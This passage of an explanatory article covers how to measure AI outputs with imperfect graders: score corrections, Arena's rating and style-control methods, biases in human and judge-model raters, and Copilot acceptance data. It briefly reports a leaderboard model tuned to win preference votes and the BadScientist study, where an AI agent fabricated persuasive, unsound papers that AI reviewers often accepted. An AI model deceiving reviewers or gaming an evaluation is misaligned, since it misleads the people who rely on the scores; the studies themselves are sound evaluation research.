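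Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labels. The usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. They then tried the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge model. For all six models, the corrected intervals contained the true share of wins at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate two closely matched models.

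### Error rates that differ between systems

Suppose a second system passes 62% of the same tasks, but its bad outputs are more plausible, so the tests catch only half of them. Its true rate is (0.62 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.45, or 27%, so it is much worse than the first system despite its higher pass rate.

Someone who measured specificity on the first system's outputs and used it for both systems would miss this reversal. With that specificity of 70%, the second system's corrected rate would be 49%, still ahead of the first system's 46%. With separate error rates, each estimated from 100 labels, the first system leads by 19 points, but that lead has a standard error of about 11 points, so confirming the reversal would take more labels.

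*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge model, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

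The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

On maths questions, the two models were almost tied, and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Finding no significant difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify using the same rates for both systems, particularly when their scores are close. Error rates have to be estimated separately for each system, and if J is near zero for any of them, improving the grader or relying on human labels makes more sense than correcting the scores.

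### The arithmetic of METR's adjustment

METR's division of the maintainers' acceptance rate by the human baseline of 68% is the Rogan–Gladen estimator with the maintainers as the grader, a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%:

true rate = (observed rate + 1 − 1) / (0.68 + 1 − 1) = observed rate / 0.68

After correction, the observed rate of about 21% becomes about 31%. That is roughly 25 points below the pass rate of 56%, in line with METR's own figure of 24.2 points.

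The 68% comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a standard error of 6.8 points, a tenth of its value. Dividing by it adds the same proportional uncertainty to the result, about 3.1 points on 31%. Combining this with METR's standard error of 2.7 points for the gap (the square root of the sum of the squares) gives 4.1 points. The gap is then probably between 16 and 32 points, a wider range than METR's but still far from zero.

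As a percentage of the human baseline, METR's result is correct whatever the maintainers' mistakes were. Anyone who instead takes 31% to be the share of AI patches that are good has to make three assumptions:

- **Every human patch was good.** If five of the 15 that the maintainers rejected deserved it, the sensitivity would be 32 out of 42, or 76%, and the true rate would be 27%.
- **Maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.** If they reject half of the good AI patches, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar, the true rate would be 42%.
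- **Maintainers never accept a bad patch.** If they accept 5% of the bad ones, the true rate would be 25%.

METR's data can't settle any of these. Researchers could test the second by having several maintainers discuss each rejected AI patch until they agreed on whether the rejection was justified.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct a score avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, devised it for scientists who have many cheap predictions from a machine-learning system and a few careful measurements. For a pass rate, the judge model supplies the predictions and human reviewers supply the measurements:

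estimate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human − judge) on the labelled sample

Suppose a judge approves 70% of a system's 10,000 outputs. Reviewers then label another 200 outputs chosen at random from the same system:

| | Reviewers approve | Reviewers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 114 | 30 | 144 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

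The reviewers approved 61% of this sample and the judge approved 72%, so the average difference is −11 points. The estimate is 70% − 11 points = 59%.

The method is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample and nobody tuned the judge on them, but its precision depends on the judge. The estimate's variance is the variance of the human-minus-judge differences divided by 200, plus the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by 10,000. Here that is 0.178 / 200 + 0.21 / 10,000, which gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Using the human labels alone would have given an estimate of 61% with a standard error of 3.4 points.

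With a poor judge, the original method can be less precise than the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses a later version that multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight, λ. At λ = 1 it is the original method, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, so an evaluator can choose the λ that minimizes the variance. In this example, the best weight is about 0.64.

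The following table applies each method to the same example:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 70% | 0.5 points |
| Human labels only | 61% | 3.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 57% | 4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 59% | 3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.64 | 60% | 2.8 points |

The raw score has by far the smallest standard error but is the furthest from the other estimates. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge because, as Fiedler explains, it is equivalent to setting λ to 1/J, which is 1.8 here and becomes very large as J approaches zero.

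In Fiedler's maths comparison, the prediction-powered method with a tuned λ and twice the usual number of labels estimated that Gemma was 0.7 points behind, with an interval that included the true lead of 0.3 points. For biology, it correctly estimated that Gemma was ahead, but it put the lead at 14.2 points, with an interval of 9.0 to 19.5 points that excluded the true lead of 4.8. It was the most reliable of the methods Fiedler compared, but it didn't fully correct for a very weak judge.

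### Which labels each method can use

The one real advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is that its labelled sample doesn't need to have the same share of good outputs as the system being evaluated. Suppose an evaluator has an old labelled set in which only 25% of the outputs are good. A grader with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity would overestimate the share of good outputs in that set by 21 points. Subtracting 21 points from the 60% pass rate in the first example would give 39%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true rate, 46%, because it takes only the grader's two error rates from the labelled set.

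Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They kept the true rate at 50% in the outputs under evaluation and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout. But the simulation kept the judge's error rates the same in both sets, a condition that did not hold in Fiedler's biology comparison.

An evaluator who can label a random sample of each system's outputs should therefore generally prefer prediction-powered inference. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the labels come from an earlier or deliberately unbalanced sample and there is good evidence that the error rates still apply. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and an extension lets those rates vary between kinds of output.

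### How many human labels a judge can save

Evaluators use judge models to save human effort, but after correction the saving may be small. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved an upper limit for every unbiased method that combines a random sample of human labels with any number of pass-or-fail verdicts from a judge. Such a method can save at most a fraction of the human labels equal to the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones.

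In the last example, the squared correlation is 0.36, so the judge saves at most 36% of the labels, no matter how many outputs it grades.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that if a judge agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds, the squared correlation can't exceed 0.5. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

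Suppose a system gets 90% of its answers right, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge rejects nine of the ten wrong ones, but also nine of the 90 right ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, so people still have to check many answers to learn how often the system fails. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answers' actual correctness is only 0.39, despite the judge's 90% accuracy.

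The savings were often smaller in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, pass-or-fail judges could halve the number of labels needed only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Earlier studies had found that prediction-powered methods rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than half.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, it can save up to three-quarters of the labels. Judges that give a probability instead of a verdict also do somewhat better. The result also assumes that evaluators randomly choose which outputs to label, though they don't have to.

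The theorem covers any inexpensive grader, including software tests. If maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, as METR assumes, its two rates imply a squared correlation of about 0.21 between test results and maintainers' decisions, so the tests could replace only about a fifth of the reviews in a random sample. But METR had maintainers review mainly patches that had passed. Under the same assumption, reviewing only those patches gives the same precision as reviewing more than twice as many random ones. The tests were therefore more useful for choosing which patches to review than for correcting the pass rate.

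Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimator is more precise than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. When both are 90%, the estimator is more precise only for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

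### Agreement on items and agreement on systems

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge model's rate of agreement with human reviewers on individual outputs, which people often cite to defend the judge, is weak evidence that it ranks systems correctly. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of outputs can score the worse of two systems ten points too high and the better one ten points too low, which could reverse their order even if they were almost 20 points apart.

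This is a worst case, but the problem does occur. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, yet when Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models against its answers instead of the answer key, the ranking changed considerably. Rankings are especially unreliable when the systems are better than the judge. Suppose several systems answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. Every extra correct answer disagrees with the judge's, so it counts as a mistake, and the best system comes last.

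A judge may be unreliable on individual outputs but still rank systems well, because random mistakes average out over many outputs. Bias doesn't average out, so collecting more verdicts from a biased judge helps little. In one test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a Llama judge compared pairs of items to find the best ones. With a budget of 120 queries, the naive method found 50% of the best items. Choosing the queries more cleverly raised this to 51%, correcting the judge's bias raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

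Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of systems that the grader ranks in the same order as human reviewers do. Four systems make six pairs, so a grader that reverses one pair has a pairwise accuracy of 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would get about half of the pairs right.

### What machine translation researchers learned

Machine translation researchers have studied this problem longer than most because they have long used automatic scores in place of human ratings. They used to check a scorer by correlating its scores for a group of translation systems with human scores. Mathur and colleagues showed in 2020 that a few outlying systems could strongly affect this correlation, as *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts.

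A made-up example shows how badly an outlier can mislead:

| System | Human score | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 70 |
| B | 82 | 71 |
| C | 81 | 72 |
| D | 80 | 73 |
| E | 40 | 30 |

The correlation is 0.99, although the automatic scorer ranks the four good systems in exactly the reverse of the correct order. The correlation is high only because both sets of scores put E far below the rest. The scorer gets the four pairs that include E right and the other six wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is 40%, and it is worse than chance at choosing between good systems.

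WMT, an annual machine translation conference, adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021 and replaced it with soft pairwise accuracy in 2024. Pairwise accuracy gives every pair of systems full weight, even if human ratings barely separate them. Soft pairwise accuracy compares how strongly the scorer's results and the human ratings each indicate that one system is better, so a scorer loses little for reversing a pair that people consider almost tied.

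*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how scorers did on about 20 translation systems per language pair. These are some of the results for the 14 language pairs with human reference translations. Scorers that did not differ significantly could share a rank.

| Scorer | Agreement on systems (rank) | Agreement on passages (rank) |
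|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, as a judge model | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
| Claude 4, as a judge model | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| YiSi-1, which compares the meaning with a human translation | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| chrF, which counts short strings of characters shared with a human translation | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| Sentinel-cand, which never sees the original text | 0.572 (16) | 0.494 (17) |
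| Sentinel-src, which never sees the translation | 0.509 (19) | 0.193 (37) |

The two columns use different measures, so the ranks are easier to compare than the scores. GPT-4.1 was among the best at ranking systems but only 18th at ranking translations of the same passage. At the second task, it did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, a scorer deliberately built so that it can't check whether a translation is accurate. A company choosing a translation service could reasonably use GPT-4.1's average scores, but the model's scores for individual translations aren't reliable enough to decide which ones a person needs to check.

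Simple scorers like chrF did better on passages in 2025 than in recent years, which surprised the organisers. The 2025 texts were longer and harder, and covered a wider range of languages. Most of the results also use a single human rating per passage, and noise in those ratings lowers every scorer's agreement on passages more than its agreement on systems. The change of measure doesn't explain the surprise, because ordinary pairwise accuracy gave very similar scores, including the same 0.849 for GPT-4.1. However, it sorted the scorers into only 10 statistically distinct groups, compared with 20 for the soft version.

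### Testing whether a judge model can replace a reviewer

An evaluator may also want to know whether a judge model is good enough to replace a human reviewer. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the judge with each reviewer in turn. The test needs at least three reviewers and usually 50 to 100 outputs that several of them have labelled.

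1. Set aside one reviewer, say Ana, and keep the others' verdicts as the standard.
2. For each output, check whether the judge's verdict or Ana's is closer to the others' verdicts. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. Calculate the judge's share of successes and Ana's.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
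5. Repeat for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.2 for expert reviewers, 0.15 for skilled reviewers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice can change the result. Suppose that on 100 patches Ana is closer to the other maintainers 20 times, the judge is closer 15 times, and they tie 65 times. Counting ties as successes for both, Ana succeeds 85% of the time and the judge 80%. The judge clearly beats Ana with an allowance of 0.2, even though Ana did slightly better, but not with an allowance of 0.1.

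Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten sets of human labels. When the models received only instructions, at least one passed on eight of the ten sets. None passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, where experts rate summaries. When four worked examples were added to the instructions, two models passed on SummEval. Results also varied within a single task. When the models assessed photographs of skin lesions, they all passed on features involving colour but struggled with shape. The models are now old, but the variation is a good reason to test a judge on the exact question it will answer.

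The test treats the reviewers' shared opinion as the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for verdicts such as pass or fail, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect score. If all the maintainers overlook a security hole, a judge that finds it scores lower than they do on that patch. The test is also harder to pass when reviewers disagree a lot. Because the test assesses individual outputs, a judge can pass it and still favour one system over another, so the judge's error rates need checking for each system.

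Few software projects have several maintainers who all review the same patches. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to cases where different people review different outputs. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human verdicts for each output, then replaces one verdict with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within the mixed panels is about as high as within the all-human ones. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. Models passed in roughly half of the cases tested, and whether they passed depended mostly on the task.

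## Finding out which features the grader rewards

A judge model can agree with human reviewers for the wrong reason. If good answers tend to be longer than bad ones, a judge that always picks the longer answer will look accurate until it compares a good answer with a longer, bad one. Two simple experiments can expose this kind of mistake by having the judge compare an output with an edited copy of it.

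A surface test changes a feature of an output that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as formatting, without changing the output's quality. A valid grader shows no preference between the two versions. A damage test makes the output worse, for example by adding a factual error, but keeps its length, formatting and tone, so a valid grader prefers the original. A grader has to pass both tests, because one that decides at random will pass every surface test, and one that detects errors may still give more weight to bold type.

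### A worked example

Suppose a company uses a judge model to compare customer-service answers. For the surface test, it copies 100 good answers and adds headings and bold type to the copies, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The judge picks the formatted copy in 70 of the 100 pairs. For the damage test, the company copies another 100 good answers and changes the refund deadline in the copies from 30 days to 60. The judge picks the correct original in 60 of the 100 pairs.

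Formatting affects the judge's choices more than accuracy does. The two effects can be compared in log-odds, the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, which is zero for an even contest. Formatting adds ln(70/30) = 0.85 to an answer's log-odds of winning, and a correct deadline adds ln(60/40) = 0.41. If the effects simply add up, a formatted answer with the wrong deadline has log-odds of 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44 against a plain, correct one, which is a 61% chance of winning. A company that used this judge to choose between two chatbots could therefore pick the one that gives customers wrong deadlines.

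In practice, the hard part is holding quality fixed:

| Feature | Edit for a surface test | What could spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Make the same points in more words | The extra words explain something |
| Formatting | Add headings, bold type and lists | The layout really does make the answer easier to use |
| Confidence | Remove "probably" and "I think" | The doubt was justified, so the edited answer is less accurate |
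| Stated authorship | Change the model's name above the answer | The writing style gives away the real author |

Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test can read a sample of the pairs and judge whether one version is better. If that person usually prefers the edited copies too, the grader's preference may be reasonable.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known acceptance data for chatbots comes from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the rankings only if users cast them before the site reveals the two models' names.

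A model's share of wins would depend on which opponents it happened to meet. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single ability score:

log-odds of A beating B = ability of A − ability of B

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes, and Arena rescales them so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, so Carbon should win 51% of the decisive votes between them. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts this gap within the margin of error. The tenth model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 26 points behind Carbon, which should win 54% of the decisive votes between those two. Larger gaps are more informative. Carbon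 should win 78% against the small model Granite 4.1 8B, which had 1,305 points.

Selective reporting can also produce differences of a few points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies had privately tested models on the site and published only some of the scores. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model and each rating has a standard error of five points, the highest rating will be about eight points too high on average, which is more than Carbon's lead. Since September 2025, Arena has marked scores as preliminary for models it tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes come in.

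### Adding style to the ratings

In 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes its answer, a method called style control. It adds features of the answers to the formula:

log-odds of A beating B = ability difference + weight × feature difference

LMSYS gave separate weights to four features. One was length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate. The other three were the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text.

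The method can separate ability from length because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers happen to be longer than their opponents', the method gives length a positive weight and lowers the ability scores of models that usually write long answers.

LMSYS divided each difference by the sum for the two answers, so that 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then put the results on a common scale and estimated these weights:

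| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models have equal ability and one answer is longer by one unit of scaled length, the longer answer has a 56% chance of winning, or log-odds of 0.249. If model A beats model B 60% of the time, its log-odds are 0.405. If A's answers are also always one unit longer, subtracting 0.249 leaves an ability difference of 0.156, so A would win only 54% of the votes if the answers were equally long.

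The weight for lists is more than three times as large when the formula leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists then includes some of the effect of length. A weight therefore depends on which other features are in the formula, so the weight for lists doesn't measure only how much people like lists.

Style control moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
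|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three of these models had tied for sixth place, and after the adjustment they were 14 places apart. Only the leader ranked the same regardless of the method.

In April 2025 Arena added emojis and tone to the formula, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. When Arena controlled for these features, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site described this version of Maverick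 as a model customised "to optimize for human preference".

Arena has since found other influences on votes. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases by adding a term for each to the formula.

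Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Anyone who quotes a rank from these leaderboards should state which version it comes from.

### When length is part of the quality

A longer answer may be better because it contains more information. If a user asks why a proof works, a model that explains every step will write more than one that gives only the conclusion, and the user may have good reason to prefer the explanation. The voting data looks the same when users prefer padding, because the longer answer wins in both cases. Style control treats all of this preference as style, so it can penalise a model for explaining things well.

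In the example of models A and B, if half of the weight on length came from useful explanation, only the other half should be subtracted. A's log-odds would then be 0.281, and its fair share of the votes would be 57%. The votes alone can't show whether this figure, the raw 60% or the fully adjusted 54% is right. LMSYS acknowledged the problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

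Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally asks users to compare the model they are using with another. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the answer they were compared with won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thought. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering dropped from second to seventh. But reasoning can improve an answer as well as delay it, and Scale AI found that it helped on harder requests. Opus may therefore have deserved to keep some of the five places it lost.

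In the same report, controlling for formatting is easier to defend for OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text where other models returned Markdown. It rose from ninth to fifth once Scale AI made the adjustment. A developer who plans to reformat the answers should prefer the adjusted ranking, because o3's disadvantage would disappear in the finished product. Someone who will use the chatbot unmodified has less reason to ignore formatting.

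The right adjustment can also differ between tasks. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it made the unadjusted formula the default for search again. A model that ranks about the same with and without style control is a safer choice than one that moves ten places. If a model does move, only a surface test can establish why.

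### Controlled tests of human raters

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a confident tone affects people's ratings. Language models wrote answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and people rated them. The raters preferred assertive answers. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements when they were asked to look specifically for errors. They gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency in their overall ratings.

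Arena's later finding about tone concerns enthusiasm rather than assertiveness, but it also suggests that manner affects votes. Arena only observed votes, so cheerful answers may have won partly because they were better in other ways. Hosking and colleagues deliberately varied the manner of the answers, which makes their result stronger evidence of cause, though the models they used are now old.

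In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Someone who wants accurate information would usually make the opposite choice. Raters can see bad grammar at a glance but may have to look up a date to find that it is false, so raters who vote quickly are likely to miss the more serious flaw.

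### Order, tone and citations in judge models

Researchers can run the same tests on judge models much more cheaply. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven language models as judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text.

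They started with pairs in which one answer was better, and changed one thing at a time. They swapped the order of the answers, padded an answer, rewrote it in an angry or cheerful tone, added a fake citation, named a famous model as the author, or told the judge that 90% of people preferred one answer. In another test, they broke the reasoning in the better answer so that it became the worse one.

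Two details of Lukassen and colleagues' design are worth copying. They sent every original prompt twice, because judge models sometimes change their verdicts when they receive the same prompt again. If swapping the answers changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, the effect of order is only eight percentage points. They also counted a judge as biased on a test only if the effect was clearly above five points.

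The tests also add citations, padding and emotional tones to the better answer as well as the worse one. If a judge penalizes unfamiliar citations, a fake citation on the worse answer would make it more likely to choose correctly, so the bias would not show up in the test. Adding the citation to the better answer would reveal the bias, because the judge would be more likely to choose wrongly.

The language models used as judges in 2026 were much less biased towards one position than earlier ones. Swapping the answers hardly affected their verdicts, but it changed the verdicts of all eight typed decision models. Each of those eight was biased on at least three of the 12 tests, and tone affected them most. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

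These models are attractive for grading millions of outputs because they cost about 37 times less to run than the 2026 language models and give more consistent verdicts, though consistent verdicts can still be biased.

### Formatting and length in judge models

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five slightly older models as judges on pairs of answers that should have tied. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with the feature being tested, minus the share in which it chose the other answer. The score runs from −1 to 1, and an unbiased judge scores zero.

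| Judge model | Markdown over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Position had almost no effect, with scores of 0.04 or less. Formatting had the largest effect on most judges, although researchers have paid more attention to position. The results for length are less certain. Each score comes from 50 pairs, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers could be due to chance. The longer answers were also about 2.8 times as long as the shorter ones, and some of the added text may have been useful.

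Soumik tested another 25 pairs in which one answer was cut off partway, so the longer answer was more complete. All five judges preferred the longer answer, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. The judges can therefore detect missing content, even though three of them also favour wordier answers.

Two people compared the versions in 30 of the formatting pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate at 53%. This is a small study, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the judges favor formatting more than readers do.

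*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar difference for length. When judge models rated how wordy other models were, their ratings correlated at 0.87 with the raw length of the text, compared with 0.44 for human raters. A long answer isn't wordy if the reader needs all of it, and the human raters seem to have taken this into account more than the judge models did.

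Averaging the verdicts of several judge models doesn't remove a bias they share. Four of Soumik's five judges clearly favour Markdown, so a majority vote among them would too. Showing each pair in both orders removes only the effect of position.

Better instructions can help judge models agree with human voters. Soumik asked judges to score five criteria and explain their reasoning, showed them each pair in both orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes rose by 11.5 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by 7.5 points to 71%. But if voters favour long or attractive answers, a judge can agree with them more often without judging accuracy any better. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judge models' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of whether models behave as intended.

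A judge that scores Markdown more highly will also pass more bad answers from a model that uses a lot of it, which is another reason to estimate a judge's error rates separately for each system.

### Preference for a judge's own answers

A judge model that picks its own answers over a rival's 60% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better. Earlier researchers separated the two explanations by using tasks with verifiable answers, according to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judges' preferences for models from their own family.

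Suppose a judge passes 30% of its own wrong answers but only 20% of a rival's. Since all these answers are wrong, the ten-point difference can't come from the judge answering correctly more often. Its wrong answers might still be more convincing to any judge, so the evaluator should give the same answers to a judge from another company. If that judge passes 20% of both sets, self-preference becomes the more likely explanation.

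Stated authorship is easier to test because an evaluator can change the label and keep the text identical. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling judges an answer was their own, or another model's, biased their verdicts in both directions. Removing the labels prevents this, but a judge may still favour its own writing style. An evaluator who compares models from several companies should therefore avoid relying on a judge made by one of them.

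### AI-written papers in peer review

Peer reviewers are graders too, and a research paper is much harder to check than a chatbot's answer. In 2025 the company Sakana AI tested whether papers written entirely by its automated research system could pass peer review. It submitted three to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025).

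Workshops of this kind usually accept about 60% to 70% of submissions, far more than the main conferences do. At a rate of 65%, three typical submissions would produce about two acceptances and have a 96% chance of at least one. The result therefore showed that an AI system could write a paper that met a workshop's standard, but it gave no reason to think that the system's papers were usually as good as human researchers' papers. Three submissions are also too few to estimate an acceptance rate.

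A reviewer's approval also doesn't establish that a paper's conclusions are right. *The AI Scientist-v2* includes a critical review that scores one of the system's manuscripts 3 out of 10 by workshop standards and 2 out of 10 by conference standards. The reviewer found the research question interesting but complained of duplicated figures, missing citations and too little evidence for the conclusions. A reader who only skimmed the manuscript could have missed all three problems.

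*BadScientist* (2025) tested AI reviewers on deliberately unsound papers. An AI agent invented the papers from a list of topics, using various strategies to make them persuasive. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed them, with acceptance thresholds based on real data from ICLR 2025, and GPT-5 checked them for signs of misconduct. Many of the papers scored high enough for acceptance, sometimes even when a reviewer had raised concerns about their integrity.

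Every acceptance in this experiment was a false pass, whereas the workshop may have been right to accept Sakana's paper. *BadScientist* therefore provides evidence only about the reviewers' specificity on papers written to deceive them. It doesn't measure how well these models recognise good research, and its results may not apply to human reviewers or newer models.

The experiment also doesn't isolate what persuaded the reviewers, because the fabricated papers differ from real ones in many ways. A paired version would start with sound papers, replace one valid analysis in each with an invalid one, and keep the writing and figures as similar as possible. If the scores barely changed, the reviewers would be responding mainly to presentation. Rewriting the sound papers in plainer prose, with the same analyses, would then show how much the writing affected the scores.

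## Reading acceptance rates for AI suggestions

Coding assistants record whether programmers accept each suggestion, so the companies that sell them collect a huge number of human judgments. GitHub's Copilot, for example, shows suggested code in grey as a programmer types and inserts it if the programmer presses Tab. Researchers at GitHub made the best-known attempt to work out what these judgments mean.

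### The GitHub Copilot study

For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage data. The survey asked how strongly people agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". They used the average answer as a score for perceived productivity.

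The usage data form a funnel:

| Event | Average per user |
|---|---|
| Opportunity to make a suggestion | 13,085 |
| Copilot shows a suggestion | 1,872 |
| The user accepts it | 504 |
| It is still mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 |
| It is still completely unchanged after ten minutes | 241 |

The acceptance rate is 504 out of 1,872, or 27%. It would be 4% if the denominator were every opportunity, or 13% if only suggestions that were still unchanged after ten minutes counted as successes.

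Ziegler and colleagues then checked which measures went with high perceived productivity:

| Measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of those shown | 0.24 |
| Accepted, as a share of opportunities | 0.22 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of those shown | 0.17 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of those accepted | 0.00 |

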